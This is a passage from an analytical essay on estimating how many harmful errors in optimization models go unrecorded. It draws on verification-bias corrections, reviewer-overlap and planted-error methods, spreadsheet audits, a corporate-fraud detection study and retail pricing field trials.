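The absence of recorded disasters is not evidence of hidden harm, even if some cases are missing from the record. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, explains that the probability of a hypothesis before an observation is a weighted average of its probabilities after each possible outcome. If a recorded disaster would make widespread error more probable, then the absence of one must make it less probable, even if only slightly.

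There is a limited exception, because errors may be common in a field whose checks are poor, and $d$ would then also be low. Suppose a careful field has 1 harmful subtle error per 1,000 projects and a $d$ of 0.5, while a careless one has 50 and a $d$ of 0.005. Over 1,000 projects, the careful field would average 0.5 recorded errors and the careless one 0.25. An absence of recorded errors would then favour the hypothesis that the field is careless by a factor of about 1.3. That factor cannot exceed 2.7 in this example, because even if the careful field recorded every error, it would have a 37 percent chance of having none to record over 1,000 projects.

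The objection therefore leaves people roughly where they were before they looked at the record. Eighty quiet years no longer support the view that harmful subtle errors are rare, but they don't show that such errors are common either. People who held either view for other reasons can keep it, though both views need evidence of another kind.

### Catastrophes are hard to miss

The sceptic's best answer is that the argument about AI concerns catastrophes, which people do not overlook. If an optimized plan had emptied a reservoir or starved a town, many witnesses would have had reason to ask why. Suppose $d$ is 0.9 for such events. Then 1,000 projects with no recorded catastrophe put an upper limit of about 0.33 percent on the rate. That record also favours a rate of 1 per 1,000 over a rate of 10 per 1,000 by a factor of $e^{9 \times 0.9}$, or about 3,300. The possibility of missing cases therefore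 does very little to weaken this part of the sceptic's case.

But a disaster is easier to see than to trace to a model. Everybody in the South Bronx could see the fires, and people still disagree about whether the RAND team's model contributed to them. For catastrophes, $d$ should therefore include the chance that investigators identify the model as a cause. If they do so only half the time, $d$ falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the limit for 1,000 projects rises to about 0.7 percent, which is still low. Difficulty in assigning blame weakens the sceptic's evidence much less than the near-invisibility of small losses does.

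The choice of $n$ matters more. Quigley and colleagues define $n$ in the rule of three as the number of opportunities for the bad event to occur. A model that sets the stock of greeting cards in a shop cannot cause a catastrophe, however badly it fails, so its good record is not evidence of how often dangerous models go wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 projects controlled anything capable of causing a catastrophe, the limit for those projects is $3/(50 \times 0.9)$, or 6.7 percent. Catastrophes may have been absent because analysts caught the dangerous errors, or because very few organizations gave a solver the power to do great damage. The record supports the claim that such disasters have been rare, but we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

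### Errors too small to notice

A harmful error can go unnoticed when many people each bear a little of the loss. This weakens another answer to the problem of missing cases, which is that an error nobody notices probably doesn't matter. That answer has some force because large losses tend to attract attention, but it works only if more harmful errors are also more visible. Otherwise, it means treating errors as harmless just because nobody noticed them.

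A hypothetical software company sells an ordering system to 5,000 independent shops. Each shop earns about 10,000 dollars a week, with a standard deviation of 2,000. Because of an exploited error, the system orders slightly too much of some perishable goods, which costs each shop 40 dollars a week. To detect this loss in its own accounts at the threshold of two standard errors, a shop would need about 20,000 weeks of results from before the loss began and as many from after, or nearly 400 years of each, so no owner will ever notice it. Together, the shops lose 200,000 dollars a week, or more than 10 million a year.

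Suppose a different error makes one shop order $500,000 worth of goods it cannot sell. The shop goes bankrupt, and everyone in the trade hears about it. Its loss equals what the unnoticed error costs in two and a half weeks.

The software company could in principle detect the small loss by pooling the results of all 5,000 shops. If the shops' good and bad weeks were unrelated, four weeks of results from before the change and four from after would be enough. Bad weather that affected many shops at once would lengthen the time needed, but not to centuries. However, the owners have no reason to compare accounts, and the software company, the only company that could compare them, may not want to know the result.

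Even when bigger errors are easier to see, smaller ones can account for most of the hidden damage. Imagine an industry with 10,000 errors that cost 1,000 dollars each, 100 that cost 100,000 dollars each, and one that costs 10 million dollars. Each group does 10 million dollars of damage. If 0.1% of the smallest errors are recorded, 10% of the middle group are, and the largest has a 90% chance of being recorded, the expected unrecorded damage is 9.99 million, 9 million and 1 million dollars respectively. About two thirds of the total damage goes unrecorded, even though larger errors are more likely to be recorded, as the sceptic supposes. To conclude that the hidden errors don't matter, the sceptic must also know that there aren't too many of them.

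This concession still gives the sceptic some support, because a loss of 40 dollars a week is not what worries people about powerful AI, and an economy can absorb a great deal of such waste. But the sceptic argued that competent people find and fix exploited errors. Saying that the unfixed errors are bearable is a different and weaker defence, and it requires figures on their number and cost.

### Whether the objection proves too much

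If failures in optimization can go unnoticed, it might seem that failures anywhere can. Lifts and aspirin have good safety records, but someone could say of either that the real failures are the ones nobody noticed. The objection would then discredit every good record, which would make it useless.

The value of $d$ differs from one field to another, and there are often good independent reasons to think it is high. People notice when a lift falls, and the building's owner cannot easily hide it. An airline, like Wald, knows how many planes took off, so it knows when one is missing. The objection should count only where there is a specific reason to think $d$ is low. Subtle errors in optimization meet that condition, since the harm they do is hard to see in an organization's results and few people publish their mistakes.

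This argument can still be abused, because a critic who has not committed to a value of $d$ can respond to every failed search for errors by saying that the errors must be even better hidden. Each such reply brings the predicted record closer to the one that would exist if there were no errors. To make a claim that evidence could refute, the critic has to say in advance what kind of error they mean, how likely people are to find it, and what result would show that this estimate is too low.

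The simplest evidence of this kind would come from errors investigators already know about, such as ones they planted in a model. Suppose auditors find 60 percent of the subtle errors in such a trial, then examine 100 real projects and find none. If real errors are no harder to find than planted ones, the upper limit on the true rate is $3/(100 \times 0.6)$, or 5 percent. That is much lower than the 30 percent limit from 1,000 unexamined projects with a $d$ of 0.01. If the auditors instead found six errors, the estimated rate would be $6/(100 \times 0.6)$, or 10 percent of projects. Either result would be more informative than another 1,000 unexamined projects with no reported errors.

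Geologists have had to defend a similar inference from missing evidence. Brewer describes a dispute about when plate tectonics, the movement of large pieces of the Earth's crust, began. Some geologists believe that certain features, such as the rock blueschist, form only when plates move. Apart from a few doubtful cases, these features do not appear in the geological record before the Neoproterozoic era, which began about a billion years ago. Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics began in that era. His opponents reply that older traces may have eroded, or that a hotter Earth recycled its crust more quickly and destroyed them.

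Stern supports his inference from the missing rocks by arguing that the geological record is reasonably complete. He reasons that erosion affects the various features differently, so if it had destroyed much of the evidence, their frequencies over time should no longer match. They do match. Other evidence of plate movement survives from an even earlier period, which he takes as a further sign that traces from the gap between the two periods would have survived too. Critics can answer that some process might have destroyed all the features equally, or that conditions during the gap might have been unusually destructive, but these are questions about how rocks survive, which geologists can study.

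Brewer thinks this is a reason to take silence seriously even when people had little chance of finding evidence. If silence is provisionally treated as a sign of absence, each side has to state its assumptions about how traces form and disappear, and those assumptions can be investigated. A sceptic about AI risk could follow Stern and compare organizations that differ in how easily they can hide a loss. If public bodies with compulsory audits report no more harmful errors than private firms that publish what they like, it becomes more believable that the private firms are silent because they have little to report.

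### Three claims that the sceptic runs together

The sceptic's third premise, that decades of use show little serious harm, combines several claims, some much better supported than others. One is that exploited errors have very rarely or never caused catastrophes. Most catastrophes are recorded, so the record supports this claim well, at least for the kinds of decisions that organizations have handed to solvers.

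A second claim is that analysts catch most exploited errors before they do harm. The sceptic needs this claim to recommend checking and repair as a remedy. Whether the record supports it depends on how often caught errors and harmful errors are each recorded. Suppose the record contains 90 errors that analysts caught in time and 10 that did harm. If both kinds are equally likely to be recorded, analysts catch 90 percent. But if 10 percent of caught errors and 1 percent of harmful ones are recorded, the true numbers are 900 and 1,000, so analysts catch fewer than half. The rates could also be reversed, because a routine correction may be too dull to publish and a costly failure may start an inquiry. In that case the true numbers are 9,000 and 100, and analysts catch about 99 percent.

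The same published cases are therefore consistent with both excellent and poor checking. A low recording rate does not automatically weaken the sceptic's case, because the effect depends on the ratio between the two rates. For subtle errors that never cause an obvious loss, that ratio is probably unfavourable to the sceptic, since people can't report failures they haven't found. For larger-scale harm, it could easily favour the sceptic.

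The remaining claim is that the errors analysts miss do little harm. A history without catastrophes does limit how much harm a typical error could have done, but the limit is very high. Below that limit, the record gives almost no information about total harm, because it omits the errors that would have to be added up. For example, when the ordering system costs each of its 5,000 shops 40 dollars a week, the owners have as little to report as they would if it cost them nothing.

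## Estimating how many errors were missed

Every limit on the hidden error rate so far has depended on an assumed recording rate. The recording rate depends partly on the chance that someone notices an error, which investigators can estimate by also looking for errors where nothing seems wrong. Doctors, software engineers and economists have developed several ways to do this.

### When only suspicious cases get checked

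A scan's sensitivity to cancer is the share of people with cancer whose scans look abnormal. Calculating it requires knowing who has cancer, which usually takes a biopsy. But people with normal scans seldom have biopsies, so most of the cancers the scan misses are left out of the calculation. Statisticians call this distortion verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have biopsies and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have biopsies and 5 of those have cancer. The scan flagged 50 of the 55 cancers found by biopsy, so its sensitivity appears to be 91 percent.

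The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983, applies the biopsy results in each group to the whole group. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had it, which suggests 50 among all 400. The scan therefore caught about 67 cancers out of 117, or 57 percent. If $n_1$ people have abnormal scans and $n_0$ have normal ones, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of biopsied people in each group who have cancer, the corrected sensitivity is

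$$\frac{n_1 p_1}{n_1 p_1 + n_0 p_0} .$$

The same calculation works for a plausibility check. Suppose a company's solver produces 1,000 plans, of which 50 look odd. Analysts investigate all 50 and find exploited errors in 40. They also investigate a random 95 of the 950 normal-looking plans and find errors in 4. That rate implies about 40 faulty plans among the 950, so inspection caught about half of all the faulty plans. If the company counted only the 44 faulty plans it had found, it would put the detection rate at 91 percent. Without the random check, it would have put the rate at 100 percent, because it would have known only about the 40 faulty plans that looked odd.

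This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on four plans. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give a formula for its 95 percent interval, which in this case is

$$0.5 \pm 1.96 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{1000}{50 \times 950} + \frac{10}{40 \times 50} + \frac{91}{4 \times 95}} .$$

The interval runs from about 25 to 75 percent. Inspection would have missed about 120 faulty plans at the lower end and 13 at the upper end. The last fraction under the square root comes from the random check and makes up 90 percent of the sum, so the best way to narrow the interval is to check more normal-looking plans. If the analysts had checked 380 and found 16 faulty, the interval would have been 36 to 64 percent.

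Cronin and Vickers warn that the correction becomes unreliable when investigators find very few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found 2 cancers instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77 percent. With one cancer it would have been 87 percent, and with none, 100 percent. They also found this problem in a published study of a test for human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent. It had found no missed cases, and one missed case would have reduced the figure to 70 percent.

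A study of a blood test for prostate cancer had a similar weakness. Its corrected figures implied that the test missed no cancers among men under 60 with very low readings. Cronin and Vickers put the size of that group at about 2,300. Using a trial that took biopsies regardless of blood test results, they estimate that well over 100 of those men had cancer.

The same caution would apply if the random check had found no faults in the company's 95 normal-looking plans. The corrected detection rate would have been 100 percent, but by the rule of three, up to $3/95$ of the 950 plans, or 30, could still have been faulty. Inspection might then have caught only 40 of 70 faulty plans, or 57 percent.

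The correction is also accurate only if the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones in the same group. Arifin and Yusof use data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom had the invasive test that settles the diagnosis. The uncorrected sensitivity was 97.5 percent, and the standard correction reduced it to 82 percent. Another method allows for the possibility that doctors were more likely to order the invasive test for patients who had the disease, even among patients with the same scan result. It gave 71 percent. The data alone cannot show which figure is right, because that depends on why the doctors chose those patients for the invasive test.

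A company can avoid this problem by choosing plans at random, but it still needs an equivalent of the biopsy. The analysts would have to compare the data with original records and ask the people who carry out the plan which costs and limits the model leaves out. For some errors, they would need measured results from a post-audit or a field trial. If their investigation also misses errors, the company will still overestimate inspection's detection rate. Suppose the investigation finds only 60 percent of the faulty plans in the random sample. The sample then contains nearly 7 faulty plans rather than the 4 found, which implies that inspection missed about 67 among the 950 and has a detection rate below 40 percent.

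### Comparing what two reviewers find

Another approach is to ask two people to look for errors separately and compare their lists. Ecologists use the same idea, called the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the second reviewer finds 80 percent of the errors on the first reviewer's list, then that reviewer presumably finds about 80 percent of all errors. When one reviewer finds $n_1$ errors, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

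$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} .$$

The formula works if the reviewers search independently and every error is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a model contains 30 conspicuous errors, which each reviewer finds with probability 0.9, and 70 subtle ones, which each finds with probability 0.05. On average, each reviewer finds 27 conspicuous errors and 3.5 subtle ones, or 30.5 in all. About 24.5 errors appear on both lists, nearly all of them conspicuous, so the formula gives a total of 38 errors instead of 100.

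The true total is 100. The reviewers have found 36 or 37 errors between them, so from an estimate of 38 they would conclude that they have missed only one or two, when they have missed more than 60. Their lists largely agree because both reviewers are good at finding conspicuous errors, and this agreement is almost no evidence about the subtle ones.

A separate estimate for the subtle errors would be correct in principle, since $3.5 \times 3.5 / 0.175$ is 70. But the two reviewers have only a 16 percent chance of finding at least one subtle error in common. When they find none in common, $m$ is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

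Experiments with spreadsheets suggest that reviewers tend to miss the same errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people working alone found 63 percent of the errors in one spreadsheet, while teams of three found 83 percent. If all the errors had been equally easy to find, three people searching independently would have found 95 percent between them. The way the teams worked may explain some of the shortfall, but a likely cause is that some errors were hard for everyone to find.

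Reviewers who work in different ways can give a better estimate. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes a test in which Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet. He gave it to 65 people, who averaged nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience, and to 11 checking tools. The tools flagged a number stored as text 82 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for people. They flagged a sum that covered too many cells only 9 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for people.

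Applying the overlap formula to Anderson's detection rates for each error gives an estimate of about 11 errors for two typical people and about 15, the correct number, for a typical person and a typical tool. The second estimate is more accurate because the tools and the people had different weaknesses. But if one reviewer checked only data and another only code, they would find almost no errors in common, and the formula would greatly overestimate the total.

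To estimate how many errors were missed in a model in use, a company would need at least two reviewers who record their findings before talking to each other. One might trace the data to its sources while the other rebuilds the model from a description of the business. Keeping the reviews separate adds little to their cost, but it is not standard practice. According to Panko, none of the intensive inspections of working spreadsheets that he reviewed had several inspectors work separately and report their own findings, so nobody could estimate how many errors remained. Even a well-designed overlap study leaves out errors that neither reviewer could find, such as a cost missing from every document they see.

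### Planting errors on purpose

Planted errors can reveal a weakness all the reviewers share, because the person who planted them knows which ones everyone missed. Mills introduced this method to software engineering in 1972. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors, they presumably find about three quarters of the natural ones too. If they also report 30 natural errors, the model probably contained about 40, which leaves about 10 undiscovered.

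The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the natural ones. In the model with 30 conspicuous and 70 subtle errors, a single reviewer finds 30.5 natural errors on average. If all the planted errors are conspicuous, the reviewer finds 90 percent of them and the estimated total is 34. If they are all subtle, the reviewer finds 5 percent and the estimate is 610. The method gives the correct total of 100 if 30 percent of the planted errors are conspicuous and 70 percent are subtle, but whoever plants them would already have to know how common subtle errors are to choose that mixture.

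An investigator can avoid guessing the mixture of errors by estimating a separate detection rate for each kind. That takes many planted errors. With only 20 subtle ones, the reviewer has a 36 percent chance of finding none, and the estimate then fails.

People tend to plant errors that are simple to define. Aurigemma and Panko cite research in which the method correctly estimated how many easy errors remained in software but failed for difficult ones. They therefore ran their own experiment with natural errors, which business students had made while building a projected income statement. Other students ran two checking tools, one of them built into Excel, on 44 of these spreadsheets, which contained 97 errors. The testers knew where the errors were and were told to give the tools the benefit of the doubt, but the tools were still almost useless. In an earlier study with 17 planted errors,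 four such tools had scored from 27 to 84 percent.

People did about as well on the students' natural errors as earlier reviewers did on planted ones, so planting errors doesn't always give a misleading result. But these were classroom errors in a task with a known answer, and some errors in a working model may be much harder to find.

For an optimization model, whoever plants the error also has to make sure the solver exploits it and the resulting plan looks normal. An analyst could take a correct copy of the workshop's model, remove the 15 dollars of repairs per chair, and run it. The solver would switch from 30 tables to 60 chairs. The analyst would then send that plan, without warning, to whoever normally approves plans, and stop it before anyone cut wood. Repeating this with many different errors would measure the detection rate of the actual inspection process.

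The planted errors should include many omissions, like the missing repair cost, because Panko reports that people are especially bad at detecting them. Errors the company has already found in its own models would be realistic ones to plant, but because somebody did find them, the estimated detection rate is still likely to be too high.

### Audits of spreadsheets in use

Auditors can also search working models for natural errors, as they have done for many spreadsheets. Spreadsheets resemble optimization models in that an error usually produces a wrong number, which users may not recognize as wrong, rather than the crash that an error often causes in a program.

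Panko combined six sets of intensive inspections, mostly by commercial auditing firms, that covered 85 working spreadsheets. Inspecting each spreadsheet typically took several days, and the inspectors found errors in 94 percent of them. These spreadsheets are not a random sample, since firms may pay for an inspection because they already have doubts. The percentage also counts any spreadsheet with at least one error, so it does not show how many of the errors affected a decision.

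How many errors inspectors find also depends on how hard they look. In three of the intensive inspections, which took about a week of one person's time, inspectors found errors in 1.2 to 2.5 percent of cells. Another group of researchers spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and found errors in 0.9 percent of cells. A study that relied on software alone found errors in 0.4 percent. That last figure may be lower because the search was weaker rather than because the spreadsheets were better.

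Laboratory tasks avoid this problem because the researchers know the right answers and can find every error. *What We Know; What We Think* (2008) reports experiments in which about a thousand people built spreadsheets from written problems. Although most had only 25 to 50 cells, 51 percent contained errors. At an error rate of 2 percent per cell, a chain of calculations across 25 cells has a 40 percent chance of containing an error, and a chain across 100 cells has an 87 percent chance.

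Working spreadsheets seem to contain errors at nearly the same rate as newly built ones. Aurigemma and Panko put the rate for new spreadsheets at 2 to 5 percent of cells and conclude that organizations remove few errors afterwards. Commercial software begins with similar rates, but extensive testing reduces them to 0.1 or 0.2 percent of lines before release. The comparison between new and working spreadsheets is rough, because laboratory tasks differ from business ones and few field studies report a rate per cell. Still, it is evidence against the sceptic's assumption that people who use a model find and fix its errors.

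The error rate in spreadsheets is weaker evidence of harm. Companies have used faulty spreadsheets for decades and most have survived, so many of the errors must be tolerable. Ordinary spreadsheets also don't search for the decision that their errors make look best, as a solver does. A solver that takes its data from spreadsheets with errors in 1 or 2 percent of cells would have many errors to exploit.

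To apply this method, an organization would have to choose optimization models at random and pay for a thorough inspection of each. According to Aurigemma and Panko, a commercial spreadsheet inspection takes a team of three to five people about 50 hours each. Inspecting 95 models at that rate would take at least 14,250 hours, or about seven years of work for one person. Checking 95 plans from the same model would be much cheaper, but the plans could all share one error.

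### Audits of optimization papers by AI agents

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could greatly reduce the effort this takes. In an August talk, *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, Udell (2026), an optimization researcher at Stanford, described audits of 50 papers, half from *Mathematics of Operations Research* and half from *Mathematical Programming Computation*. The agents rebuilt the experiments from each paper's text, ran the published code and compared the two. Each audit takes about 40 minutes.

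The agents produced 1,105 candidate findings, an average of 22 per paper. One was that a program that checks benchmark results accepts a worse solution as optimal. Another was that a paper claims a method is 2.5 times as fast, while the published timings show 1.32 times. Udell's team audited its own work first and listed eight problems, including a labelling error that spoiled 10 of 66 test cases.

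Experts have not yet decided which of the 1,105 findings are real, and Udell explicitly makes no claim about how common errors are in these papers. An estimate would require two more numbers. One is precision, the share of the agents' findings that are real, and the other is recall, the share of real errors that the agents find. The estimated number of errors is then

$$\frac{1{,}105 \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}} .$$

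If half the findings are real and the agents find 40 percent of the errors, the 50 papers contain about 1,380 errors. If a fifth of the findings are real and the agents find 80 percent, the papers contain about 280.

Results from other projects give some idea of these numbers but can't replace them. In an audit of 2,500 papers, experts confirmed 263 of 316 sampled findings, a precision of 83 percent. On a test with 713 planted errors, the best AI model located 39 percent when it could point to ten passages per paper. On another test, with 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code, the best recall was 47 percent. The tasks and tools differed, so multiplying 1,105 by 0.83 would not give a reliable count of errors.

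Udell says that measuring how common errors are would require a representative sample of papers and a more exhaustive audit to compare the results with. For deployed models, companies would also have to give auditors their code, data and a written description of what each model is supposed to do. Many researchers publish these, but companies usually keep them private. Agents could then find where the code differs from the description, but they would not discover a repair cost that nobody had written down.

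### A sudden rise in scrutiny

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud normally goes undetected by studying an outside event that made people look much harder for fraud in some companies than in others. The audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed soon after an accounting scandal at its client, the energy company Enron, in late 2001. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American public companies, and all of them had to find new auditors. The new auditors, as well as journalists and investors, had strong reasons to suspect these companies and look for hidden fraud.

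The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody expected Andersen's collapse, so the prospect of extra scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting a fraud before then.

The estimate depends on two assumptions. Suppose the same share of companies in each group, $f$, had committed fraud, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. If people detect a share $a$ of frauds under normal scrutiny, then the rate of exposed fraud among the other companies, divided by the rate among Andersen's clients, is

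$$\frac{f \times a}{f \times 1} = a .$$

The researchers did this for four measures of misconduct. Their published totals and ratios imply the following numbers of cases.

| Measure | Cases among 353 former Andersen clients | Cases among 2,404 other companies | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by auditors | 7 | 14 | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 | 117 | 0.34 |
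| Alleged securities fraud | 15 | 48 | 0.47 |
| Enforcement by the US securities regulator | 13 | 46 | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues base their main estimate of the detection rate on the top two rows, because new auditors were most likely to expose those kinds of misconduct. The estimate is 0.33, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 0.45, so about two in three frauds normally go undetected. In an average year, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that share by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10 percent were committing fraud, detected or not, with an interval of 7 to 14 percent. Using the detection rate for securities fraud alone, 0.47, would lower this to 7 percent, but the researchers consider that rate too high because a new auditor would have little chance of exposing misconduct such as price fixing. All these frauds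 are allegations, since the companies settled out of court.

If the extra scrutiny missed some fraud at Andersen's clients, the normal detection rate is lower than estimated. For example, if the scrutiny exposed only 80 percent of the fraud, an estimated rate of 0.33 would fall to about 0.27. The researchers therefore describe their figure as an upper bound.

But the figure is an upper bound only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no evidence that Andersen's clients were worse. One measure was the share of companies that later corrected their accounts, which was 16.4 percent for Andersen's clients and 13.7 percent for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but if it was real and lasted, the detection rate for corrected accounts would be about 0.40 instead of 0.34.

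The researchers also repeated the comparison for misconduct that came to light between 2004 and 2006, when the extra attention should have faded. The ratio was close to 1 for enforcement and for corrected accounts. It was 0.63 for securities fraud, but there were too few cases to distinguish that from 1. These results make it less likely that Andersen's clients were simply more prone to misconduct. The small numbers remain a concern for fraud exposed by auditors. If there had been 5 cases among Andersen's clients instead of 7, the estimated detection rate would have been 0.41 instead of 0.29.

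The one-third figure should not be applied to optimization. A wrong labour time should be easier to find than fraud, because nobody is trying to hide it. But public companies have annual audits, a regulator and lawyers who profit from finding fraud, and most optimization models have nothing similar. The study still shows that most serious problems can escape notice even when many people are paid to look for them.

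A similar study of optimization models would need an event that exposed some of them to unexpected scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their quality. The collapse of a software supplier might do this if its customers had to have their models rechecked. Researchers would also need records of the errors found at those customers and at comparable firms, and would have to count only errors made before the collapse.

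The US Army Corps of Engineers came close to such an event. According to Aurigemma and Panko, opponents of its environmental projects inspected its planning models, found errors and caused it legal trouble. The Corps then required teams of specialists to inspect every new model, which takes a few hundred hours. But comparing errors before and after that rule would not give a clean estimate, because modellers who expect an inspection may work more carefully.

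An organization can choose which models receive extra scrutiny without waiting for a scandal. Suppose it picks 100 of its 400 models at random for intensive review. The reviewers find harmful errors in 20 of them, while a year of normal use reveals such errors in 6 of the other 300. The rates are 20 percent and 2 percent, so normal use exposes about a tenth of the faulty models within a year, or a smaller share if the reviewers also missed some.

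## What measured results show

An investigator can also measure what a model's decisions achieved, without searching the model for errors. Measuring every decision in a sample gives ordinary-looking plans the same scrutiny as odd ones. A field trial shows whether the solver is worth using by comparing its decisions with those made by people or older software. A post-audit compares the results with the model's own forecast, which shows whether the model overrates the decisions it leads to. A system can do well in a trial and badly in a post-audit. For example, if the delivery company's model had forecast a saving of 1.5 million dollars, the actual saving of 900,000 dollars would have fallen short of the forecast but still beaten the old routes.

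### Three causes of a shortfall

Results may fall short of a forecast because of the optimizer's curse, in which the chosen option's estimate was too optimistic by chance. Another possible cause is ordinary forecast bias, which makes the estimates for all options too optimistic. A third is an exploited structural error, which makes the estimates for particular options too optimistic and so leads the solver to choose them.

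The workshop can find out which cause is responsible. With repairs missing from the accounts, the model predicts that 60 chairs will earn 2,100 dollars a week, but they earn 1,200. Suppose the owner also returns to the old plan of 30 tables for a few weeks, and the tables earn 1,800 dollars, as predicted. The problem is then specific to chairs. If the tables had fallen short of their forecast by a similar proportion, the model would be too optimistic in general.

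The owner then recalculates the profit on a chair from a new month's accounts. If the original 35 dollars had come from an unusually good month, the new figure would be close to the true 20. But the new accounts also leave out repairs, so the figure is 35 dollars again.

| Cause | Forecast for a plan chosen without the solver | Forecast for the solver's plan | New forecast for the solver's plan, with fresh data in the same model |
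|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast bias | too high | too high | too high |
| Optimizer's curse | about right | too high | about right |
| Exploited structural error | about right | too high | too high |

A real shortfall may have all three causes, and these comparisons then show how much each contributes. The fresh data have to go through the same model, because a new model might also remove the structural error.

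### Trials of pricing and stock decisions

Field trials are the sceptic's best evidence. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes one at Zara, the Spanish clothing chain, where managers had always set clearance prices by judgement. The researchers and Zara's pricing team built a forecasting model and a solver to choose the price cuts. They tested the system in every Belgian and Irish store from January to March 2009. In Belgium, the solver proposed prices for 12 of the 20 groups of women's clothing, mostly classic designs, and managers priced the other 8 as before. In Ireland, the two sets of groups were swapped. Seven other Western European countries, where managers priced everything, served as a reference.

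The measure was realized income, which is clearance revenue as a share of what the stock would have earned at regular prices. In the reference countries, it was 2.2 percentage points lower for the 12 classic groups than for the other 8. In Belgium, where the solver priced the classic groups, it was 0.5 points higher for them, so the solver appears to have added 2.7 points. In Ireland, where the solver priced the other 8, the classic groups were 4.8 points behind, which suggests a gain of 2.6 points. Zara's clearance sales usually bring in about half of the full price, so these gains are worth a little over 5 percent of clearance revenue.

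Caro and Gallien repeated the calculation for two earlier years, when the solver did not exist. In 2007 the Irish stores already showed a 2.3-point difference in the same direction, almost as large as the gain in the trial, while the Belgian stores showed a 1.7-point difference in the opposite direction. With 2007 as the baseline, the solver's estimated gain is 0.3 points in Ireland and 4.4 in Belgium. The average of 2.35 is not far below the original 2.65, so the overall gain looks real. But the estimate comes from two countries, and the significance tests probably overstate its certainty because they treat each store as a separate observation.

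The trial also included a kind of post-audit, comparing weekly sales forecasts with actual sales. The forecasts for individual price categories were off by about 24 percent on average. Across all the groups together, the forecasts followed actual sales closely and were slightly too low, mostly in the first weeks. If the solver had been choosing prices because the model overestimated demand at those prices, sales should have fallen short of the forecasts. The overall results are therefore good evidence against a large exploited error of that kind.

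One group of clothing in Ireland was an exception. In the third week, its forecast was 35 percent too high, and managers suspected that the solver was recommending high prices because the model overestimated demand. From then on, they used their own prices for that group whenever these differed from the solver's. If their suspicion was right, they used measured sales to catch an exploited error, as the sceptic would expect. But the researchers' headline gain of 2.9 points, or about 6 percent of revenue, excludes this group from the Irish calculation.

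The trial lasted only one season, and because managers could veto any price, it measured the solver and the managers' checks together. Two weeks after the final price cuts, Irish stores had sold 80 percent of the stock in the solver's 8 groups, while Belgian stores, where managers set the prices, had sold 90 percent. Keeping prices higher brought in more clearance income, but unsold clothes take up space that Zara wants for its new collection. Realized income would not reflect any sales lost for lack of that space.

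More recent trials are shorter. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports on 4- to 10-day tests of a pricing algorithm at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Profit rose by an average of 6 percent, and sales and revenue also increased. Zalando then put the algorithm into regular use. Tests this short can show whether customers buy at the new prices, but not whether they would otherwise have bought the same items a month later.

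*ORPR* (2025) describes a 30-day trial of a system for reordering stock at the Chinese retailer JD.com in September 2025. The new system made the decisions for some combinations of product and warehouse, and the company's existing algorithm made the rest. The researchers report significant cost savings, and by October the system was managing 331 products. They compared holding costs, stock turnover and how often products were in stock, but left out losses from stockouts because nobody can observe what customers would have bought if the product had been available.

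An error that makes a solver order too little would show up mainly in lost sales. Suppose a product costs 1 dollar a month to store and earns 10 dollars when it sells. If a system underestimates demand and stocks 30 fewer units for a month, the firm saves 30 dollars in storage, but it loses 50 dollars if the shortage prevents 5 sales. The trial counts only the savings. The in-stock rate could help reveal the error, since it would fall if the product kept running out.

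The way a firm assigns forecasts to products can also bias a trial. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) analyses tests of two demand forecasts that differ mainly in their average level, for products that share limited capacity. Using each forecast for a different set of products tends to overstate the effect of switching everything to the new one, while alternating all the products between the two forecasts tends to understate it.

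Suppose a warehouse has room for 100 units and stocks two products, each of which could sell 60. Under the old forecast, the firm orders 40 of each. In a trial, it uses the new forecast for one product and orders 60, which fits alongside 40 of the other, so the trial shows a gain of 20 units. When the firm uses the new forecast for both products, it would order 120 units but has room for only 50 of each, so the gain is 10 units per product. The JD.com trial also divided its decisions by product and warehouse, so it may have overstated the gain in the same way if the products competed for space.

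A perfectly designed trial can find a real gain even when the solver is exploiting an error in the model. Suppose a solver raises profit by 8 percent in 95 equally large product groups and lowers it by 30 percent in 5 others, where an error misleads it. The average gain is 6.1 percent, and the firm is right to adopt the system. The firm could find the error by comparing results with forecasts for each group, but it may not bother if it is pleased with the average.

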